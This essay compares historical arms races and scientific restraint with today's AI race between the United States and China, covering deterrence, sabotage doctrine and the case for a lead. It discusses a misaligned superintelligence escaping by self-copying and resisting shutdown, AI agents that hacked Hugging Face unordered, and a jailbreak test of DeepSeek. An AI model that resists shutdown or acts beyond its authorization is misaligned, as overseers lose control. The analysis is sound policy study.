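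Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, by which time the United States had already set off five nuclear explosions. Even with extravagant assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses, they found that energy losses always exceeded gains. They called it disquieting that the margin shrank as the temperature rose, until at an extreme temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could come near that temperature, and hot air also loses energy in another way, which provided further safety. They still recommended more work.

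The often-repeated claim that the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton 17 years after the events she described. In her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe later insisted that the group had found the reaction impossible, not merely unlikely. If Compton did set such a limit, the 10% chance of catastrophe that some AI builders now give is more than 30,000 times higher.

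Ord praises the physicists for checking whether the bomb was safe but doubts that they checked well enough. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking badly wanted the bomb for their country. He compares their calculation with a mistaken one from 1954, when scientists at Los Alamos expected an early hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons in the Castle Bravo test. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

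The comparison is fair in that the people who planned Castle Bravo overlooked a whole reaction, and a margin of safety within a calculation doesn't protect against a process the calculation leaves out. But the physicists in 1942 had a less delicate problem. They needed to show only that energy losses would exceed gains, not to predict the size of an explosion, and they could do so while assuming the worst wherever they were unsure. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. The project could have done both without breaking secrecy.

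Compton, Oppenheimer and a few colleagues settled the matter among themselves. No legislature or foreign government had a say, and the public didn't know the question existed. A similar question arose in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Heisenberg whether scientists could be absolutely certain of keeping a chain reaction under control, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but sometimes joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

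## Other weapons built or refused for fear of a rival

Allied physicists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided not to build one. The United States' postwar rival, the Soviet Union, did build one. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test. Within weeks, many of the same physicists were arguing over whether to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

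### The hydrogen bomb

The physicist Herbert York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists predicted the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and that its first test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Many officials had forgotten the prediction or never knew of it, and some physicists now feared that the Soviets were ahead.

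Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of Berkeley had poor evidence when they argued that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb first. They made the argument on 10 October, over lunch with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a memorandum of the conversation. The two physicists said that Pyotr Kapitsa, a Russian, was a leading authority on the light elements the bomb would need. They also said that the Soviet Union would struggle to match America's stock of ordinary atomic bombs, and so had a strong incentive to get the hydrogen bomb first. They were guessing about Soviet motives, and they were wrong about Kapitsa. He had opted out of bomb work and was under house arrest at the time, which according to Stone (1994) lasted seven years and was a result of that decision.

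Edward Teller had wanted to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb, since 1942. In 1945 he told Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, only delay it by some years. In October 1949 he wrote to his colleagues at Los Alamos that Soviet progress was at least comparable to their own, and that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, said that they knew almost nothing about Soviet work, and concluded that they should go as fast as their resources allowed. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, says the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, in August 1953.

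The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. Eight of the nine met at the end of October under Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and unanimously hoped that nobody would develop it. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that it "should never be produced". When a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether the committee had opposed only a crash program, as people often say, he answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, though he also said that the opposition could not have been permanent.

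The other two, Fermi and I. I. Rabi, thought the United States should renounce the Super and invite other countries to pledge to do the same. Such a pledge would need no inspectors, because no country could be sure its Super worked without testing it, and other countries could detect a test.

All eight also argued that if the Soviet Union built a Super first and used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. One of them, Lee DuBridge, later calculated that about thirty atomic bombs could have the same effect as one Super, which would take as much material and reactor time as eight atomic bombs.

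The committee's position had weaknesses too. Galison and Bernstein point out that its members had supported slow work on the Super since early 1947 and didn't explain why they turned against it just after the Soviet test. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Senator McMahon attacked the moral argument, saying he saw no ethical difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage.

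The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told President Truman that they couldn't settle the question themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told him that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for seven minutes, a meeting that McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, described in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. All three nodded, and he said, "we have no choice."

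Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody in the room knew how far the Soviets had got. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who pushed hardest for the bomb, had asked his colleague Henry Smyth, a physicist, whether America could risk not having it if the Soviets could build it and might try. Smyth wrote back, "I don't know."

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb and was trying. York reports that both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. But the Soviet Union was not ahead. The American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it didn't work, and Soviet scientists struggled with it until early 1954. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 was far smaller, and the Soviet Union first matched the 1952 American design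 in November 1955.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back too?

Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, couldn't see how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Bundy agrees that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect that to work. Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have gone ahead either way.

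York nevertheless thinks restraint would have been safe. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets ignore America's example and test a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. The United States hurries to catch up after the smaller Soviet test of 1953 and gets its own between September 1955 and April 1956, at best two months before the Soviet test and at worst five months after it. A gap of a few months would hardly matter, because building such weapons in large numbers takes years. In the meantime, America would have had many more atomic bombs, including one that yielded half a megaton.

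York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come several years later than it did, partly because fallout from the 1952 American test may have contained hints about the design. Holloway, relying on a Russian weapons scientist's account from closed archives, reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test. This makes a long delay less certain but doesn't affect York's worst case. Holloway also reports that American intelligence leaks first interested the Soviets in hydrogen bombs, and that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 each made their work more urgent. So American restraint would probably have slowed the Soviet bomb without preventing it.

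Bundy accepts York's technical argument but not his politics. He thinks any president who held back and then saw the Soviets succeed would have suffered terrible political damage, though this would have hurt the president more than it endangered the country. Bundy concludes that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, an all-out program or unilateral renunciation, but that somebody should have offered him a third. That option could have been a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, developed from Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which each side could have checked from outside the other's territory. Bundy doubts that Stalin would have readily agreed, and he doesn't claim that a ban would have lasted, but neither government ever asked the other. In 1952 Vannevar Bush privately urged Acheson to seek such a ban before the first test made it pointless, but by then the program had too much momentum.

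### Bethe and Sakharov

In October 1949 Teller tried to recruit Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, to work on the Super. Bethe was tempted, but then he had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if America won, the world afterward would not be one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down. After Truman's decision, he led twelve physicists in a public appeal for the United States to promise never to use the bomb first.

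Bethe began to help after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, hoping at first that the bomb would turn out to be impossible. In the spring of 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Bethe spent much of the following year at Los Alamos helping to build it. He later said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. People at AI companies now give both reasons. Bethe went on to advise President Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban, though it is hard to say whether he needed to have worked on the bomb to do that. In 1954 he testified that he still felt he had done the wrong thing.

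Sakharov had turned down weapons work twice before 1948, when he was put on the Soviet hydrogen bomb project without a choice. He came to believe in the work, thinking the world would be safer if both sides had the bomb. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* quotes him recalling the "exceptional and crucial importance" of preserving the balance through mutual deterrence. Truman's advisers feared a Soviet monopoly for much the same reason Sakharov feared an American one, and each side's program confirmed the other's fear.

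A weapons designer who believes in a balance still has to decide when to stop. After the Soviet Union tested an enormous bomb in 1961, Sakharov worried that no aircraft could reliably deliver it and thought of putting it in a giant torpedo aimed at enemy ports. An admiral told him that such mass killing was repugnant to him, and Sakharov was ashamed and dropped the idea. The American Institute of Physics treats the story with some caution, because it comes only from Sakharov's memoirs and Stalin had endorsed a similar torpedo in 1952.

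Sakharov had already learned how little say he had over the weapon. At a dinner after the successful test of November 1955, he proposed a toast to their bombs exploding only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a crude joke implying that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. Sakharov later argued against atmospheric tests and contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned them. After his essay on nuclear war and freedom of thought appeared abroad in 1968, the government barred him from secret work.

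### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Neither superpower came closer to unilateral restraint with a whole class of weapons. Nixon could do this because he thought the United States didn't need them and would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in April 1972.

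The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Milton Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their program at the end of 1971. The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. The treaty provided no way to detect this because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site verification in Britain's draft.

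The usual explanation is that the Soviets thought the Americans were cheating. The FBI and the US Army had tried to make them think so. From 1965 they fed false information to Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its program. The White House and the CIA didn't find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed any of Nixon's announcement.

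Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports did not cause the decision to break the treaty. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention the reports, but those papers date only from 1986 onward, so they are weak evidence about 1971. Other evidence also supports his conclusion. The Soviet Union had started its program in 1928, when no other country had one. Its intelligence agencies never found a site of the supposed American program. Its weapons threatened NATO's forces in Europe but couldn't reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so they were a poor deterrent against an American attack.

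False belief may still have made the Soviet program larger. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) summarizes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, and reports that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. This is compatible with Leitenberg's conclusion, since officials can exaggerate a rival's work to justify expanding a program they have already decided to pursue.

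A Soviet defector revealed the program in 1989. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. He denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. As of 2014, Russia still had not opened its three main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

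The American decision therefore failed as an example to the Soviet Union. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because the United States gave up little that it wanted.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite two months later. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have enough of these missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

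American intelligence agencies had no good way to check how many missiles the Soviets had. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from early 1960 forecast 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force, which would get many of the new American missiles, thought the number would be near the top of that range. In September 1961 the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. This was still too high, as a later estimate published by the State Department reported that the Soviets had deployed their first type of intercontinental missile on only four launchers.

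| When analysts made the estimate | Date it referred to | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Mid-1960s | First type of missile, in use in 1961 | 4 |
| Mid-1960s | Mid-1964 | 205–235 |

Dwayne Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty about Soviet missiles, but that definitive proof came only from a flight in late 1961. Until then, nobody could rule out missiles hidden in Siberia. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It attributes the crisis to the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the panic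 did begin before the worst estimates.

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap with the Soviet Union and learned soon after taking office that it probably didn't exist. His administration expanded the American missile force anyway, and by the late 1960s the United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reportedly told Kennedy that about 1,000 Minutemen was the smallest number Congress would accept.

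The State Department later estimated that the Soviet Union had between 205 and 235 launchers by mid-1964, slightly more than the early 1960 estimate had predicted for 1961. This is consistent with a security dilemma, in which the Americans armed against missiles that didn't exist and the Soviets then built them in response. However, the Soviets would surely have built many of them anyway, and their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave them another reason to hurry.

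### Wiener refuses to share his work

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked during the Second World War on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. After the war, a researcher developing guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that after Hiroshima a scientist couldn't treat handing over information as an innocent act. He thought guided missiles would mainly kill civilians, and he did not intend to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

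Wiener could refuse fairly easily because he was famous, had a permanent job, and, as a mathematician, needed little more than paper. He kept turning down military money until he died in 1964. But he wrote in his letter that the researcher was free to ask the government for the report, so he was withholding only his own help. Others developed guided missiles without him, and much of MIT's research came to depend on military funding. His refusal protected his conscience and gave later scientists an example, but it can't have slowed the missiles much.

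### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to take DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals and put it into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain types of experiments until they understood the dangers better.

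As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for potentially more dangerous experiments and a continued ban on the riskiest ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned their recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience showed that the work was less dangerous than people had feared.

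The pause lasted about seven months and succeeded partly because it was so limited. It covered a few kinds of experiment that only a small number of laboratories could do, and most of those laboratories depended on the same public funders. There was hardly any industry yet. A biologist might lose a discovery to a rival who cheated, but the rival would have to publish the result to get credit for it, and so would be caught.

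None of this applied to secret weapons laboratories. The pause held among scientists who wanted to publish, but it could not have restrained people who wanted to hide their work. The organizers had left biological warfare off the agenda. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar, and Leitenberg describes how the secret Soviet program was meanwhile starting to use the same new genetic techniques to improve its weapons.

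### The pledge against missile defense

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, and his Strategic Defense Initiative began offering money to universities. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a pledge not to seek or accept that money. They thought the shield wouldn't work, and that trying to build it would provoke the Soviet Union and undermine the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's top twenty physics departments.

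Signing together made refusal easier, because nobody had to stand out. Many signers also gave up little, since they had other funding and might never have applied for the program's money. The program's managers said they had more university proposals than they could fund, and most of the budget went to companies and government laboratories. The government had spent about $30 billion on the program by 1993, when it dropped the plan for a comprehensive shield.

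The signers may have helped persuade Congress to spend less than Reagan wanted, but other influences were probably stronger, especially the technical failures and the end of the Cold War. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002 and has deployed limited missile defenses since.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the rival real? | Did anyone check the estimate? | Could each side verify restraint? | Did the scientists keep a say over use? |
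|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, but it wasn't ahead | Not before the decision | Largely, by detecting tests | Very little |
| Soviet biological weapons | The feared American program ended in 1969 | Soviet agents looked and found nothing | No | No sign of it |
| Missile gap | Yes, but much weaker than feared | Yes, by satellite | Yes, once satellites worked | No |
| Wiener's refusal | He named none | Not applicable | Not applicable | Only over his own future work |
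| Recombinant DNA | Only competing laboratories | Yes, through later experiments | Mostly, through publication | Yes, over open research |
| Missile-defense pledge | Yes | Signers doubted the shield more than the threat | Partly, by satellite | No |

In all three cases where the weapons were built, the rival had real weapons, but the builders were wrong about something important. The Soviet Union was not ahead on the hydrogen bomb, the United States was not cheating on biological weapons, and nearly all the Soviet missiles that Americans feared in 1961 did not exist. People who race have to show both that their rival is dangerous and that it is doing the particular thing they fear.

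Better information alone didn't stop the American missile buildup or the Soviet biological weapons program. The Americans learned that the missile gap they feared didn't exist while they could still have built far fewer missiles, and the Soviets had years to notice that they couldn't find an American biological program. Neither government had said beforehand what discovery would make it stop. Joseph Rotblat had in effect done so when he joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb. By the time the evidence was available, both programs had supporters with other reasons to continue.

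Being able to check that a rival was holding back helped only when somebody proposed an agreement. In 1950 the United States could probably have verified a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, but it didn't propose one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on biological weapons that they had no way to verify. Scientists had the most control over recombinant DNA research, where they ran the laboratories and no general or president urgently wanted the results.

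These are only six cases, chosen because they are famous. People remember dramatic races and public refusals more easily than projects that officials quietly turned down, so the selection probably makes building look more common than it was. Programs that stayed secret may be missing too, since historians know about the Soviet biological weapons largely because people defected. The cases are also not independent. Five were part of the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, with some of the same people on both sides of the argument, and the sixth took place during that rivalry.

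## Deterrence and keeping a lead over China

American AI builders most often name China as their rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. A country might want advanced AI to deter China, or to get so far ahead that China can't threaten it. Most people who argue for beating China to advanced AI want superiority. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by contrast, wanted an atomic bomb in 1940 only to deter Germany from using one.

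### What deterrence requires

Deterrence works by threatening retaliation, so the defender has to know who attacked and have enough weapons left to strike back. The attacker has to believe that the defender would do so. The defender also has to control its own weapons, because a threat to retaliate means little if they might go off even without an attack.

The United States and China already deter nuclear attacks on each other with nuclear weapons, so the question is how much deterrence advanced AI would add. It would probably make attackers harder to identify, because a missile's launch site is visible but a cyberattack may go unnoticed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without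 being ordered to, and if American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, it might look like an attack by the United States.

AI is also easy to destroy because it runs in large data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. A country could hide copies of its best model, but it would still need many chips to run them. Nuclear weapons are much better protected on submarines and mobile launchers, unless a rival's AI learns to find them. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat AI tracking. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

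Threats to use AI against a rival are hard to make believable. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win. A state also can't easily prove what its AI can do, because a rival that learns how its power grid could be shut down will fix the flaw. Control of the AI depends on alignment, and a state that hasn't solved alignment is threatening its rival with a system that could attack them both.

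Advanced AI would therefore be a poor deterrent compared with the nuclear weapons these countries already have. It might still be very useful for defense, or for winning a war.

### Deterring an AI

Deterrence would work even less well against a misaligned superintelligence. A system that had copied itself across the internet might be hard to find or to link to an attack, and it would have no cities to protect. People could threaten to shut it down, but almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to try to switch it off. Both then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate, so threatening to shut the AI down could provoke it to attack.

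The AI might not believe a threat to switch it off, either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to depend on AI for more and more of their livelihoods, so switching it off would do people more and more harm. The AI would also be both the weapon and the attacker, so nobody would control the weapon. People could use a second AI against the first, but only if they had aligned the second one. If all of its AI were misaligned, a country with twice as much AI as its rival would be in more danger than if it had none.

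A weaker AI that still needed people to run its hardware might be easier to deter. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile system would come before it reached superintelligence.

### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) quotes both phrases as giving China and Russia good reason to worry.

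In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said a lead could also make AI safer. If the United States and China are level, each has to worry that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate, so it is too risky for either to slow down. But if the United States is two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months" of that time on safety and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

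Amodei preferred to widen America's lead over China mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips, because developing AI faster leaves less time to be careful. He didn't think the race to the top could work between the two countries as it does between American companies. No law binds both governments the way an act of Congress can bind all the American companies. He thought treaties might make things "10% safer", which would be worth having, but that only truly compelling evidence of danger to every country could achieve much more. He told people who want a pause that their most important task was to produce that evidence.

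Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, sets the goal at a lead of 12 to 24 months, to give democracies time to set rules for AI and strengthen their defenses before China has equally capable models. It says Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, and asks what would have happened if China had got such a model first. Anthropic also fears that AI will let the Chinese government automate surveillance and repression, which have always needed many human enforcers. It argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate.

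Anthropic wants the United States to get this lead by enforcing its chip controls better and stopping distillation attacks. In a distillation attack, a Chinese lab sets up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from an American model, then trains its own model on them.

A lead over China allows more time for safety work only if the developers who hold it are willing to give some of it up. In Anthropic's good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 "and the lead is growing", with no mention of anyone slowing down. By the estimates Anthropic cites, the actual lead in May was "at least several months", so six months of safety work could have used up all of it.

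The lead over China also belongs to the United States rather than to any one company. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, it might still be ahead of China, but it would fall behind OpenAI. Amodei's six-month slowdown would therefore require a law that makes every American company slow down, and he began asking for one in 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it for alignment work, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt the last step. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either disarm China or intimidate it into accepting the regime. American leaders would also have to want a safety regime once they were that powerful, and the current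 administration has shown little concern about alignment.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American project to reach superintelligence first because they think China would try to stop it. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system, and at their mercy if they kept control. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

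Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from a dash for dominance because it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training runs, data or chips.
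3. Open cyberattacks disable power plants or the cooling in its data centers.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower steps of the ladder would usually be enough. A state could bury its data centers, but building them would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage them during construction. They consider MAIM the default already, but they want states to maintain it by making the ladder clear to each other and building data centers far from cities. They also recommend inspections, so that states don't attack data centers that only run chatbots. The standoff is supposed to delay superintelligence while the two sides work out how to check on each other.

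This plan is attractive partly because it doesn't require states to agree about the danger. A government that thinks alignment is easy still has a reason to stop a rival from gaining total dominance. But while nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, MAIM requires a state to detect and sabotage a rival's project before it is finished.

It could be hard for a state to notice a rival's progress in time. A large data center is visible from space, but a satellite can't show whether its computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives cover to secret sabotage. But sabotage won't deter a rival that takes it for a bug, and the rival may also retaliate after an ordinary failure that it blames on sabotage.

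There is also no obvious place to draw the red line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, but companies are approaching it gradually. Even if China would sabotage a company that went from no automation to full automation overnight, it would still have to decide whether to act when 30% of the research is automated or 70%, and the United States would have to guess which.

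The most serious objection is about escalation. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine either country risking war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. If neither would, the threat to escalate that far is empty. A state might take the risk, they add, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, so the threat is most believable when there is least time to use it carefully.

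### Why racing might defeat itself

People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous. They don't try to show that superintelligence is possible or that it would be hard to control.

A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. China would therefore have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The project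 might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centers. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

This is a problem for Amodei's plan. A large lead gives the leader time to be careful but also gives the other side a reason to attack, while a small lead is less provocative but leaves little time. Spying makes the problem worse, because China will keep up if it can steal the research and will have more reason to use force if it can't.

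A decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved slowly, rivals would catch up or step in, so only a very sudden jump in capability could put one country permanently ahead. Such a jump would leave researchers the least time to improve methods for controlling AI. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. Katzke and Futerman think that liberal democracy, which the race was meant to protect, might not survive this.

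Their argument is weaker against someone who wants a lead but doesn't expect it to be decisive. Anthropic took roughly this position in *2028*, which says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line. But if a lead isn't decisive, falling behind is also less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the loser may eventually catch up if superintelligence doesn't allow total domination. People who use China to justify a 10% risk of catastrophe can't easily claim both that losing would be a permanent disaster and that winning wouldn't alarm China into attacking.

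Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, so the checks on an agreement need not be perfect. They expect superintelligence projects to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, though they acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many places, would make checking harder. That expectation was optimistic even in 2024, and it is more so now that the companies closest to superintelligence use the same kinds of chips and data centers to train their products and to sell them.

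### What China wants and how close it is

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, denies that China has been racing to superintelligence. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In a book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he makes the stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

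Some of those actors had an obvious interest in the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. Their interest is a good reason to check the claim, but the claim could still be true.

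The evidence about the Chinese government's public conduct mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret program is possible, but it would need a lot of chips, and China is short of them.

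Anthropic says that Beijing is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because a government can want the world's strongest AI industry without trying to build superintelligence first. Anthropic also says that Chinese policy gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and the state. Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, as American ones are. The American government hasn't raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

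China is much further behind in hardware than in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures overstate China's shortage, because Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent computing power abroad. Anthropic thinks these workarounds and distillation explain why Chinese models were only several months behind in May, though it also credits the talent of Chinese researchers. If such a large advantage in chips has produced a lead of only several months, a two-year lead will be hard to get.

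Anthropic also says that Chinese companies take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and gains if readers distrust them. The government test is independent evidence, though it is more informative about misuse than about loss of control.

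Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is. The two governments could then create the race they fear, as OpenAI's founders helped to do when they set out to beat DeepMind.

### Talks in late 2026

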